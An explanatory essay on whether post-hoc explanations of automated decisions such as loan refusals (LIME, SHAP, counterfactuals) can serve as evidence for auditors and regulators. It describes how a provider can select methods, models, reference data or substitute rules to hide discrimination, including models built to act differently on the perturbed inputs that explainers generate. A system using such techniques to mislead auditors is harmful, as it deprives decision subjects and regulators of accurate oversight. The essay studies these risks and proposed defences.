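# Can Manipulable Explanations of AI Decisions Serve as Evidence for Audits and Regulators?

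## What is a post-hoc explanation, and what would it be evidence of?

When a bank uses a statistical model to decide on loans, it can give a refused applicant a computed explanation, such as the inputs that counted most against her or the income at which it would have lent. The explanation is post-hoc if a method separate from the model computes it after the decision. The applicant may use it to decide whether to complain or try again, a regulator to assess how the bank treats whole groups of customers, and a judge to rule on whether the refusal was lawful. In this example, the bank is the provider, the party that controls the model and usually produces the explanation. The applicant is the decision subject. An auditor is anyone other than the bank who checks whether the model or its decisions comply with a rule.

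### The model and its decision

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, write such a model as a decision function f(x). Here x stands for the numbers that describe a person, and f turns them into a decision or into a score on which the decision rests. Suppose, for illustration, that the bank uses this function:

f(x) = 30 + 2 × income (in £000) − 3 × debt (in £000) + 5 × years at current address

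The bank lends to applicants who score 100 or more. The applicant earns £30,000, owes £10,000 and has lived at her address for two years, so her score is 30 + 60 − 30 + 10 = 70, and the bank refuses her the loan.

Explaining this model takes no separate method, because anyone who has its four numbers and the threshold can work out the decision for any applicant. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, remark that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, and researchers call such models inherently interpretable. But many models are far too large to read. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, trained a small neural network to predict law students' grades from three inputs, and even that network had 941 weights. Post-hoc methods leave the model as it is and study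 how its output responds to its inputs. They therefore work, at least in principle, on any decision function, and they don't require the provider to disclose the model.

### Three ways to compute an explanation

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) relies on the fact that a complicated function often looks nearly straight close to a single point. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, create thousands of altered copies of a case, have the model score each one, and give more weight to copies closer to the original. They then fit a linear model with only a handful of inputs to those scores, and its coefficients are the explanation. Whoever runs the method sets how many copies to make, how quickly their weight falls with distance and how many inputs may appear. The explanation describes the model's behaviour near one applicant, and an input that matters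 little there may matter a great deal elsewhere. On the bank's linear function, a fit to the raw inputs would return the weights 2, −3 and 5.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It starts from the model's average output over a reference dataset, the cases it compares the applicant with. It then reveals her actual values one input at a time and records how much each one changes the expected output. The order can matter. Suppose a bank deducts 30 points only from people who have both a low income and a short time at their address, and the applicant has both while the reference case has neither. Revealing income first attributes the whole deduction to time at address, and the reverse order attributes it to income. SHAP averages over all orderings and gives each input −15. Lundberg and Lee prove that only one set of numbers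 satisfies three conditions they regard as desirable, including that the attributions and the starting value add up exactly to the model's output. But the proof assumes that someone has already chosen what to substitute for an input the method treats as unknown.

For a linear model with independent inputs the averaging collapses into a short formula:

attribution of input i = weight of i × (applicant's value − reference average)

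The attributions then sum to the applicant's score minus the average score, as *Interprétabilité des modèles* (2020), a French paper on insurance, shows by adding up the terms. The table applies the formula to the refused applicant twice, first comparing her with all applicants and then with applicants who recently arrived in the country.

| Input | Weight | Applicant | Average, all applicants | Attribution | Average, recent arrivals | Attribution |
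|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (£000) | 2 | 30 | 40 | −20 | 32 | −4 |
| Debt (£000) | −3 | 10 | 8 | −6 | 8 | −6 |
| Years at address | 5 | 2 | 6 | −20 | 2 | 0 |
| Score | | 70 | 116 | −46 | 80 | −10 |

Both calculations are correct, and both explain the same decision by the same model. In one, her short time at the address counts against her as much as her income does, while in the other it doesn't count at all and debt becomes the main reason. Bordt and colleagues found a similar reversal using a toy dataset of two groups. Switching the reference dataset from everyone to one group moved almost all the attribution from one input to the other.

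A counterfactual explanation names a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a person refused a loan on an income of £30,000 who would have got it on £45,000, and the same two figures fit the applicant here. To find such a statement, they search for an altered case x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

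The first term penalises the difference between the output for x′ and the target output y′, and the second penalises the distance between x′ and the real applicant x. They raise λ step by step until the output is close enough to the target. For the distance d, they suggest dividing the change in each input by that input's typical spread in the data (its median absolute deviation) and adding up the results.

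Which counterfactual is closest depends on how distance is measured. The applicant would also have reached 100 points with no debt, or with eight years at her address instead of two. If the typical spread is £10,000 for income, £4,000 for debt and three years for residence, the three changes have distances of 1.5, 2.5 and 2, and income gives the closest counterfactual. Without the scaling (with money still in thousands), the distances are 15, 10 and 6, and the closest counterfactual is a longer stay at the address. Wachter and colleagues had a similar problem with their data on law students. For a student with a grade-point average of 3.7, the search gave an impossible counterfactual average of −1.6 under an unscaled distance, and 3.5 after scaling.

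### Four things an explanation might prove

The most direct claim is that certain inputs moved this decision. This is true if the bank computed the explanation on the function that actually refused the applicant, but only relative to a method and a comparison, which the bank would have to state. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated function generally has no single true internal reason for a decision, so LIME, SHAP and other methods each summarise a different property of the function. These summaries can still be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was right on 94 percent of the posts held back for testing. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which have nothing to do with either subject. This was a lead that the training data confirmed, since the word occurred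 in 22 percent of the examples and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. The applicant has no such data, so can't check an explanation this way.

A judge is more likely to care whether the bank used a forbidden attribute. Suppose the law bars the bank from considering national origin. In a narrow sense, the bank has not used it if changing that attribute alone would change no applicant's decision. The bank's function meets this test because national origin is not among its inputs. In a wider sense, the bank must also not use a permitted input as a proxy for national origin. Years at the current address may well be such a proxy, because people who have just arrived in a country cannot have lived at an address there for long. Which sense applies is a legal question, but an explanation of one decision is poor evidence of non-use in either sense. The SHAP formula assigns zero to an input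 whenever the applicant's value equals the reference average, however large the input's weight. In the right-hand half of the table, this happens to years at the current address.

Counterfactuals have the same weakness, as Wachter and colleagues acknowledge. If the closest counterfactual changes a person's race, then the person's treatment depended on race, but a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't rule out that dependence. In their law-school data, the counterfactuals for black students changed the students' race while those for white students did not, although the same network scored both groups. A white student's explanation would not have shown that the network's scores could depend on race.

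The regulator asks whether the system as a whole is fair, which is a question about rates across many people. One common measure is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. Say the bank approves 120 of 200 applicants from group A and 42 of 100 from group B. The rates are 60 and 42 percent, so the gap is 18 percentage points. The four-fifths rule uses the ratio of the rates instead. It comes from United States guidelines on hiring and other employment selection. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), federal enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) has the same threshold. If we borrow the rule for loans, the ratio is 42 to 60, or 0.70, which is below the threshold of 0.80. Approval rates of 10 and 7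 percent would give the same ratio but a gap of only three percentage points, so the two measures can give quite different impressions of the same bank.

The rule's standing is in doubt. On October 16, 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, sent for review a final rule that would rescind the interpretive parts of its guidelines, according to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). Those parts probably include the guidance on adverse impact. Liability for disparate effects in employment would remain, because it arises from the Civil Rights Act itself.

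A claim of fairness is true if the rates satisfy whatever measure the relevant rule adopts. Demographic parity is only one possible measure, and it ignores differences between the groups in income or debt, which a bank will say it is entitled to consider. An explanation of a single refusal contains no group rates, so it can't settle whether the claim is true. Checking that a model's inputs all seem acceptable doesn't settle it either. Wachter and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which favoring inputs that people considered fair made the resulting algorithms less accurate and slightly more racially biased. They think large-scale statistical analysis is likely to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions.

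Of the four claims, a counterfactual comes closest to supporting the one about what the applicant herself could change. That claim is true if the bank lends to her when she returns with an income of £45,000. This requires the bank to be using the same function and everything else about her to have stayed the same. The second condition can easily fail. If she gets the higher salary by taking a job in another city, her years at the address fall to zero, her score is 30 + 90 − 30 + 0 = 90, and the bank refuses her again. For this reason, Wachter and colleagues suggest computing linked changes together, such as income and career. This is also the only one of the four claims that she can test without anyone's help, though the test may take a year or more and require her to change jobs.

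### Statements and measurements

Suppose the bank uses recent arrivals as its reference dataset and writes to the regulator that the applicant's years at her address contributed nothing to the refusal. This is a provider's statement about its own model, since the bank chose the method and the comparison, ran the calculation and reported the outcome. Now suppose an auditor submits two versions of the applicant to the model, one with two years at the address and one with eight, and sees the score rise from 70 to 100. Her result is a measurement, because she chose the inputs, observed the outputs and drew the conclusion herself. It contradicts the impression the bank's letter gives, even though the bank's arithmetic is correct.

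Any of the techniques above can produce either a measurement or a statement, depending on who carries it out. SHAP values are a measurement if a regulator computes them with a reference dataset she chose, while an approval rate that the bank reports about itself is a statement. Bordt and colleagues concede that some tests of a model resemble explanation algorithms, but insist that the examiner has to design and run them. An examiner who can send inputs to the model can calculate the demographic parity gap on her own data, and in their view she then has no further use for the bank's explanations.

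People routinely rely on what others tell them, including experts whose reasoning they cannot follow. Bordt and colleagues attribute this trust to two conditions. The listener can test the explanation or have another expert test it, and the speaker expects to keep dealing with the listener and would lose by being caught misleading them. An applicant can count on neither condition when all she has is a single letter from a bank that has already refused her and whose interests conflict with hers.

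Measurements can mislead too. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, list published attacks on fairness metrics alongside those on explanations. How much an auditor can measure also depends on her access. The two scores of 70 and 100 are evidence about the refusal only if they came from the model that refused the applicant.

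## Why does it matter whether the explainer and the reader have opposed interests?

A bank's engineers want to know why its model refused an applicant so that they can find mistakes, but when the applicant asks, the bank has a reason to prefer an answer that gives her nothing to challenge. Bordt and colleagues (2022) base their argument on this difference. They call a context cooperative if everyone involved wants the same thing from the explanation, as in debugging or scientific research, and adversarial if the provider and the reader have opposed interests. Their adversarial examples include loans, jobs, university admissions, bail and sentencing. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Raidl, Bordt and colleagues, 2022), a shorter account for general readers, contrasts the bank with a cancer-detection system, where the programmer, the doctor and the patient all want an early diagnosis with plausible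 reasons.

The context is adversarial if the bank expects that applicants might use an explanation against it, even if the bank is honest. Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations of single decisions, such as those from LIME and SHAP, have many uses in cooperative contexts but are "pointless or even harmful" in adversarial ones.

### Why the provider has a choice

Some people want an explanation as grounds for trusting the system. Others want to act on it, either by contesting the decision or by doing better next time. A false explanation defeats both purposes. If a bank tells an applicant that her income was the obstacle when it was her address, she may spend a year raising her income and never challenge the rule about addresses.

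The explanation therefore has to be true, and Bordt and colleagues ask whether a true explanation exists. Unlike a witness, who can report what she saw, a model works only with the inputs that somebody recorded. Suppose smoking caused a patient's disease, but the data include age and blood pressure and not smoking. An explanation of the diagnosis may then give age as the reason, even if everyone involved has the best intentions.

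The more serious difficulty is that a complex model's decision has no unique true reason, even in terms of the model's inputs. LIME, SHAP, counterfactual methods and retraining the model without an input are all reasonable ways to define "contributed to the decision", and no mathematical argument establishes one of them as the correct definition. Researchers can reject a method whose results don't depend on the model at all, but many methods pass that test.

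When a decision has several defensible explanations, someone has to choose among them. In an adversarial context, the provider will choose one that suits it, and that choice is hard to attack because the provider doesn't have to lie. In a cooperative context, having several explanations can be useful, because the provider will look for the one that helps the reader most.

### Choosing the method and its settings

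Bordt and colleagues identify four things the provider can choose, the first of which is the explanation method. They demonstrated the effect of this choice on data from the 1994 US census, with 12 inputs for each person. A gradient-boosted tree, which adds up the results of many small decision trees, predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 and was right in 87 percent of test cases. The researchers then applied four attribution methods to one person's prediction. SHAP attributed a large share of it to age, while a method based on counterfactuals attributed the largest share to capital gains.

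Their charts show individual people and give no overall rate of disagreement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of six methods on four benchmarks, which found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between methods that many people treat as interchangeable. A correlation of 1 would mean that two methods ranked the inputs in the same order, and 0 that their rankings were unrelated.

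Counterfactuals give the provider even more to choose from. On the German Credit dataset, which has 20 inputs per borrower, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person with a common type of model. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou ran ten counterfactual algorithms on one refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset. One algorithm found no counterfactual. Of the others, one changed only the bank account entry, another only the applicant's other investments, and a third all 14 inputs, including age and sex. By switching algorithms, a lender could have put any input into this applicant's explanation.

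The provider next chooses the method's settings, such as the number of altered copies in LIME or the measure of distance for counterfactuals. Some of these settings have good defaults, as Bordt and colleagues acknowledge, but not all do. Goethals and colleagues point out that some counterfactual programs accept a list of the inputs that may appear in an explanation. This setting is especially useful to a provider with something to hide, because a bank that leaves race off the list will never send out a counterfactual that mentions race.

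A provider may be able to get a different explanation without changing any settings. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, repeated the same SHAP calculation for the same person and the same trained model. Each run drew a fresh random sample of 100 reference cases, as practitioners commonly do to save computing time. With a neural network and the large credit dataset Give Me Some Credit, the most important input differed in 42.9 percent of the pairs of runs. A bank that disliked its first result could run the program again. The problem varies a good deal with the data. On German Credit and a diabetes dataset, the input that usually came first did so in about 96 to 97 percent of runs. Larger reference samples can also make the results steadier, but they take more computing time.

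### Choosing the model

Two models can make nearly the same decisions and still have different explanations. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote) on ten measurements from diabetes patients to predict whether the disease would progress more than in the median patient. The linear model was right in 71 percent of test cases and the forest in 74 percent, and their predictions agreed 94 percent of the time. Their SHAP explanations differed even for a patient on whom they agreed.

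Counterfactuals can depend on the model in the same way. For a typical person in the German Credit data, the researchers generated a varied set of counterfactuals that would reverse the decision of a gradient-boosted tree. Fewer than half of them also reversed the decision of a logistic regression, although the two models had initially made the same decision and had similar accuracy (76 and 74 percent). The difference was larger on a breast-cancer dataset, where many counterfactuals that changed a single measurement reversed a linear model's decision, but none reversed the decision of a random forest with a similarly low error rate.

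Opposed interests matter partly because explanation methods often evaluate a model on combinations of inputs that hardly ever occur in real life. A provider can change the model's output for these combinations, and so change the explanations, without changing its decisions about real people. Some researchers have used this to falsify explanations deliberately, but Bordt and colleagues stress that ordinary choices of architecture and training settings have similar effects. An examiner can object to code written to deceive much more easily than to a bank's choice of a regression over a random forest.

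The same paper describes an experiment with the breast-cancer data, which contain 30 measurements of cell nuclei. The researchers trained one linear model on the correct diagnoses and another on random ones. The first was right 96 percent of the time and the second 36 percent, yet their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart. A useless model also has weights, and SHAP can calculate their effects correctly, so the similarity isn't due to an error in SHAP's arithmetic. But a reader cannot infer from a sensible-looking explanation that the model has learned anything.

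### Choosing the comparison

The remaining choice is the reference dataset. Changing it removed years at the address from the refused applicant's explanation earlier, and it can hide a preference for one district in the same way. Suppose a lender uses this score and lends to anyone who reaches 30 points:

score = 0.5 × income (in £000) + 20 × favoured district

The second input is 1 for people who live in a district the lender favours and 0 for everyone else. An applicant who earns £30,000 and lives elsewhere scores 15, so the lender refuses her. It can explain the refusal by comparing her with all its customers or only with her neighbours. The table gives the SHAP values for both comparisons, calculated with the formula for linear models.

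| Input | Weight | Applicant | Average, all customers | Attribution | Average, neighbours | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (£000) | 0.5 | 30 | 50 | −10 | 40 | −5 |
| Favoured district | 20 | 0 | 0.8 | −16 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | 15 | 41 | −26 | 20 | −5 |

The district is the main reason for her low score when she is compared with all customers, but when she is compared only with her neighbours, income accounts for the whole difference. Yet the district decided her case, because with the same income in the favoured district she would have scored 35 and got the loan. The comparison with her neighbours hides this because the same rule lowers their scores too. A neighbour who earns the group's average income of £40,000 scores only 20 and doesn't get a loan either. The lender could still defend this comparison as comparing like with like.

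The same thing happens with any attribute and any model if everyone in the reference dataset shares the applicant's value. The lender's statement is still true if the question is why she scored lower than her neighbours. Hwang and colleagues point out more generally that the reference dataset is part of what SHAP measures, so changing the dataset changes the quantity being measured.

The choice of reference data does not always matter this much. *RelShap* (2026) treats the choice between the training data and the full dataset as negligible when their distributions match, and identifies the danger as reference data that differ substantially from the training data. The neighbours differ in this way, because none of them lives in the favoured district while 80 percent of all customers do. A reader could notice this from the composition of the reference dataset, but not from the attributions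 alone.

An explanation also depends on how it represents the model's inputs, a choice that is easy to overlook. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) changed only this representation and left the model alone. For one person in a census dataset, age was the most important input, with a weight of 0.99. When they grouped ages into 12 bands of equal width, its weight fell to 0.37 and it dropped to fifth place. Merging White people with Asian or Black people in one category could reduce the importance of race almost to zero. Analysts routinely group ages and merge small categories, so a provider could easily justify either step.

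LIME may be less sensitive than SHAP to such grouping, though this is not necessarily an advantage. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) offers several possible reasons for the difference, including that LIME's results already vary 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's, so random variation may hide the effect.

### How much freedom does the provider really have?

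Despite these examples, a provider may not always be able to get the explanation it wants. Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *X-Hacking*, tested how much the explanation could be changed by choosing among accurate models. For each of 23 datasets, they trained a standard random forest and noted its most important input. They then used automated software to search for an hour for a more accurate model in which that input was no longer among the top three. They found none for about a third of the datasets, but for a similar share, almost every more accurate model had different top inputs.

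They also searched directly for accurate models that gave a chosen input low importance. For 14 datasets, the search demoted the leading input in under six minutes. But when they gave it 12 hours and tried the four leading inputs of every dataset, it failed to demote 20 of the 92. A simulation suggested an explanation for these failures, which is that a model can shift importance from one input to another only to the extent that the two carry the same information. In the simulation, if all the inputs were independent, the model could not do so without losing accuracy. A bank's data on income, occupation and district will usually overlap somewhat, but the amount depends on the particular bank's data.

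Sharma and colleagues present no evidence that anyone has used this technique in practice. The technique also requires foresight, since a bank has to pick its model before making the decisions it will later explain. By contrast, the bank can change the reference dataset after a complaint arrives.

This freedom reduces what a reader can learn from an explanation. Suppose a regulator thinks it equally likely that the district matters in a lender's model and that it doesn't. The lender sends her an explanation that omits the district, as it also would if the district didn't matter. If she knows that the lender always reports the district when it matters, she can conclude that it doesn't matter here. If the lender can always find a defensible explanation that omits it, she has learned nothing, and the probability that the district matters should stay at 50 percent. If the lender can do so for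 two out of three models in which the district matters, the probability should fall only to 40 percent, because (2/3) ÷ (2/3 + 1) = 0.4.

So "pointless" is accurate only for a provider with complete freedom. The calculation also applies only to explanations that favour the provider. If the lender's letter names the district as the main reason, the applicant can treat it as an admission, because the lender had no obvious motive to invent that reason.

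### Interests that partly agree

Most real relationships are less clear-cut than the two contexts suggest. Bordt and colleagues count medical diagnosis as cooperative only "to a degree". A company that builds a system for recognising skin cancer will want to give doctors helpful explanations while they develop it together, but after a misdiagnosis it may prefer an explanation that blames the doctor. Financial interests can also conflict. Goethals and colleagues suggest that a hospital could favour explanations that point towards expensive treatments and an insurer those that point towards cheap ones, while the patient has interests of her own.

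Within a bank, interests are partly opposed and partly shared. The team that built a model wants it approved, while the colleagues who validate it are supposed to find its faults. But the bank loses money if the model misjudges who will repay, so both groups want to know if it relies on something irrelevant. They may be much less interested in discovering that it disadvantages a group of customers profitably. The same SHAP chart could then be good evidence within the bank about the model's errors and poor evidence about discrimination. So one should ask whether interests conflict over a particular question, rather than whether an industry is cooperative.

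If a refused loan applicant can become a customer who repays, both she and the bank gain from a counterfactual that tells her how. But the bank may not want every applicant equally. Goethals and colleagues describe a provider that suggests small, practical changes to the people it prefers and large or impossible ones to everyone else. Each counterfactual would be correct, and the model might treat the groups alike.

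Repeated dealings, such as a bank's with its regulator, are a more promising source of honesty, since a bank caught lying would lose trust that it needs later. But that prospect deters misconduct only if someone can discover it, and an explanation selected from several true ones contains no false statement to discover. Applicants who compared letters might notice that the bank had switched methods from person to person. Goethals and colleagues think such switching would attract attention, because a chart of attributions looks nothing like a counterfactual. But a bank that always compared applicants with their neighbours would show no switching, and every letter would still omit the district.

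### Does ambiguity call for better standards?

Some researchers argue that the disagreement between methods isn't troubling. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a difference between two attributions is informative only if both methods use the same comparison and the same rule for altering inputs. Usually they don't, so they compute different quantities and shouldn't be expected to match. The paper proposes checking that both methods explain the same output and divide the inputs in the same way before comparing the rest.

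Bordt and colleagues anticipated this reply and said their point was exactly that the methods measure different things. The reply holds for an expert who knows which quantity each method computes and so sees no contradiction. But an applicant who reads that income was "the most important factor" doesn't know that the phrase has several meanings or that the bank picked one of them.

In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, three of the four 2022 authors (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) propose treating an explanation like any other statistic, which is useful only if people know what question it answers. They think counterfactuals pass this test because they show what would have to change to get a different prediction. Feature attributions generally fail it, because the methods are all supposed to measure importance but give different results. This view is more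 favorable to counterfactuals than the 2022 paper was, but it doesn't solve the earlier problem, because the bank can still choose which of a hundred counterfactuals to send, even if the meaning of each is clear.

A philosophical defence of these explanations has the same difficulty. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) compares them with idealised scientific models, which can improve our understanding even though they are not strictly true, provided users know where the simplification departs from reality. Scientists who build their own models can know this. In a dispute over a loan, the bank knows it, and the applicant depends on the bank to share it.

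Goethals and colleagues conclude that governments should take the choice of explanation method away from providers. They want public bodies to agree on a method for each situation, giving the people affected a say, and independent auditors to check compliance. Until then, they would require providers to disclose the method and its settings. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting how results vary over many runs, which would make it harder to present one favorable run as the explanation.

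The evidence supports these proposals better than it supports rejecting explanations in general, at least for choices that a rule can specify. In the example of the two districts, if the lender had to disclose its reference dataset, the applicant would learn that it had compared her only with her neighbours. She could then ask for the comparison with all customers and see the −16. But the lender could still choose its model even if the explanation method were fixed, and disclosure helps her only if the lender truthfully describes what it computed.

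## Can a reader tell that an explanation is false?

A bank can mislead an applicant without writing anything untrue, by choosing a method, model or comparison that suits it. It can also lie by explaining a model other than the one that refused her. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) asked whether the recipient could detect such a lie. They compare the provider to a bouncer who turns people away from a club because of their skin colour. He can't admit this because it is illegal, so he gives each person another reason they are likely to accept, such as their shoes.

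### One explanation

Say a bank lends to native-born applicants who earn at least £25,000, but to foreign-born applicants only if they earn at least £45,000. It refuses a foreign-born woman who earns £30,000. The bank then looks for a substitute model that ignores national origin and would also refuse her. The rule "refuse everyone who earns less than £45,000" meets both conditions, so the bank explains that rule to her instead of the one it used.

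Le Merrer and Trédan assume that she can check whether the explanation fits her case and whether it fits the decision. It fits her case because she earns less than £45,000, and it fits the decision because the rule requires the bank to refuse her. The letter falsely claims that the rule applies to everyone, but she can't check that from her own case.

The bank can always find a substitute rule, because exactly half of all possible yes-or-no rules based on permitted inputs give the decision she received. The share is half because each rule that gives her decision has an opposite that doesn't. Many of these rules would sound absurd, such as one that refuses only people with her exact profile. But Le Merrer and Trédan show how to get a plausible one from a decision tree, a model that applies a series of tests to the applicant's data. The provider deletes every test of a forbidden attribute and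 keeps the branch that the applicant would have followed. In the example, this produces the £45,000 rule.

That rule is also correct for every other foreign-born applicant. If the woman returns with an income of £45,000, the bank will lend to her, and she will have even more reason to believe the letter.

A model's owner can mislead even a regulator who runs LIME or SHAP on the model herself, as *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed. The paper describes models that predict whether an input is a real person or one of the altered cases that these methods generate, then apply a discriminatory rule to real people and a harmless one to the altered cases. Slack and colleagues built such models for three datasets, on reoffending, violent crime and credit, with discriminatory rules that used only race or gender. They report that standard versions of LIME and SHAP did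 not flag the sensitive attribute as important for any test case.

Researchers have since proposed defences against this deception. In *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) compare the model's answer for each case with its answers for similar people in data that the auditor collected herself. If the answers for altered cases look much more out of place than those for real people, the model is probably treating the two differently. They report that this method exposed the deception on several real datasets, but they assume that the provider doesn't know when the audit takes place. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes another defence.

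### Comparing many explanations

The refused woman could learn more by talking to other applicants. If she met a native-born man who earns £30,000 and got the loan, she would know that her letter was false. Le Merrer and Trédan call two such people an incoherent pair, because they have the same permitted inputs but received different decisions. A model has at least one possible pair of this kind if and only if it depends on a forbidden attribute. A single pair therefore proves that the model uses such an attribute directly. It doesn't address permitted inputs that act as proxies, which Le Merrer and Trédan (2020) set aside in the journal version of the paper.

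To measure how rare these pairs are, they trained 30 small neural networks on the German Credit data and treated four attributes as forbidden. They then gave each of 50 borrowers the forbidden attributes of the other 49 in turn. Replacing all four attributes together changed the decision in 4.25 percent of cases. Replacing only one changed it less often, from 0.27 percent for sex and marital status to 2.27 percent for being a foreigner. Setting one attribute to a random value changed it in 8.09 percent of cases, but a provider might recognise such profiles as artificial.

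The paper estimates that a tester would need between 160 and 2,555 pairs to be 99 percent confident of finding an incoherent one. These numbers seem too high. If each pair is an independent draw at the average rates, 107 to about 1,700 pairs are enough for 99 percent confidence, and the published numbers correspond to 99.9 percent. By either estimate, an applicant who knows a few other customers could not realistically test enough pairs, but an auditor who can submit thousands of invented profiles could do so fairly easily. Le Merrer and Trédan point out that the provider could make this harder by limiting the number of queries.

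Real applicants rarely match on every permitted input, so a group that pools its letters has to compare similar people instead. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how many records this takes. In their framework, an explanation consists of a region around the applicant and a simple rule that is supposed to describe the model there. For example, the region might contain everyone with an income of £25,000 to £35,000 and a debt of £8,000 to £12,000, and the rule might be that the bank refuses them all. The explanation method Anchors uses this format, and LIME also fits the framework, with a linear rule instead of a constant one.

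The error of one explanation, which the paper calls its local loss, is

local loss = share of people in the region for whom the rule and the model disagree

If the bank approved 50 of the 1,000 people in the region above, the local loss is 5 percent. The auditor chooses a threshold, such as 10 percent, and tries to estimate what share of all the bank's explanations have a local loss at or above it. She has a random sample of people with their decisions and explanations, but can't choose whom to ask about.

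Her difficulty is that she can only test an explanation on other people in its region. Let λ be the share of the population in the smallest region and ε the error she will tolerate in her estimate. The paper's lower bound (Theorem 4.1), with the constants from its proof, is then

n = 1 / (2592 × ε × λ^(1 − 8ε))

For any auditing procedure, there is a model and a set of explanations for which an estimate from n or fewer records is inaccurate at least a third of the time. The bound holds for nearly all realistic populations if ε is below 1/48 and λ is below ε². The table shows the bound for a tolerance of 0.01.

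| Share of people in the smallest region | Number of records that is still too small |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 12,800 |
| 1 in a billion | 7.4 million |
| 1 in a trillion | 4.2 billion |

Regions this small can be unavoidable when a model has many inputs. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example in which the data lie on three concentric spheres and the model assigns the middle sphere to one class and the other two spheres to another. For a point on the outer sphere, a linear rule either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most a 3^(1−d) share of the data, where d is the number of inputs. That share is one in 1.2 billion with 20 inputs and one in 69 trillion with 30. The example is artificial, but they expect something similar with images, because an explanation of one photograph hardly applies to any other. For explanations with a constant rule, such as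 those from Anchors, *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) gives further theoretical support to the finding that auditing requires very large samples when regions are very small.

Auditing becomes feasible when regions are larger. The paper's upper bound (Theorem 4.2) comes from a procedure that sets some explanations aside and tests each one on the remaining people in its region. The number of records needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. If every region contains at least 1 percent of applicants, 100,000 records will put about 1,000 or more people in each, enough to estimate an explanation's error to within about three percentage points.

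Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that, in complex settings with many inputs, users can't rule out that explanations are completely made up. Their theorem is narrower, because it concerns precise estimates of the share of bad explanations. With a tolerance of 0.01, the proof relies on the difficulty of telling a provider with about 50 percent bad explanations from one with about 54 percent. An auditor who only wanted to know whether most of the explanations were invented could use fewer records, but she would still need some people who share a region. If the regions don't overlap and each contains one person in a billion, she should expect to find the first such pair only after about 40,000 records. The broad conclusion is therefore plausible for images. It is much less plausible for a loan model with a few inputs, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg themselves think that Anchors can give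 auditable explanations of such data.

The theorem doesn't cover SHAP, because a SHAP explanation specifies neither a region nor a rule. This is little help to the reader, because a statement that income contributed −20 to one applicant's score implies nothing about anyone else's decision, so other applicants' records can't contradict it in this way.

An explanation can be misleading even when its local loss is low. The bank could define the woman's region so that it contains only foreign-born applicants, and the £45,000 rule would never be wrong within that region.

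### Detecting a selected counterfactual

Checks for false statements also miss a provider that sends a true counterfactual and withholds a more revealing one. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) calls this cherry-picking. In its definition, the provider has a set of models and methods that generate candidate counterfactuals, and a criterion for ranking them. The provider cherry-picks if it sends any candidate other than the top-ranked one.

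To apply this definition, an auditor must know the real candidates and the real criterion, but she knows only what the provider tells her. In one of the paper's examples, a lender refuses a loan to a woman of 30 with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. It would have approved a man with an income of €28,000 and otherwise the same details, or a woman of 31 with a permanent job and €26,000. The first alternative changes two inputs and the second three, so a lender that ranks by the number of changes should send the first, which reveals that gender matters. But if it measures distance on rescaled inputs, the second is slightly closer, at 1.025 against 1.044. The lender can look at both, send the second and then declare that it always ranks by distance. Both criteria are respectable, and the applicant's letter doesn't show when the lender chose between them.

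Hinns and colleagues tested how much access helps an auditor, using a random forest trained on census data and a counterfactual program called DiCE. Their imaginary provider avoided counterfactuals that changed sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor with the code, random seeds and stated criterion can rerun the whole procedure. When the provider falsely claimed to rank by distance, the rerun showed that some of its counterfactuals were not the closest available. When it claimed to rank by the number of changes, the auditor found no discrepancies in the first 10 cases but 8 in the first 100. This is partly because the first sample was small. At a rate of 8 percent, a random sample of 10 cases will contain no discrepancies 43 percent of the time, while a sample of 36 has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one. But a larger audit wouldn't help if the provider had picked a criterion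 that fitted all the explanations it wanted to send.

Without the seeds, the auditor can't repeat the run and has to look for signs of cherry-picking in the quality of the counterfactuals. The researchers made 100 comparisons between runs that could change any input and runs that could not change the sensitive ones, averaging over the same 500 people each time. In 25 of them, the restricted run needed fewer changes, so the cherry-picked explanations looked better than the honest ones. An auditor who has only the explanations finds it practically impossible to detect cherry-picking unless the provider has also made a checkable claim about its model. For instance, if the provider says the model is linear, the counterfactuals may be too complicated to have come from a linear model.

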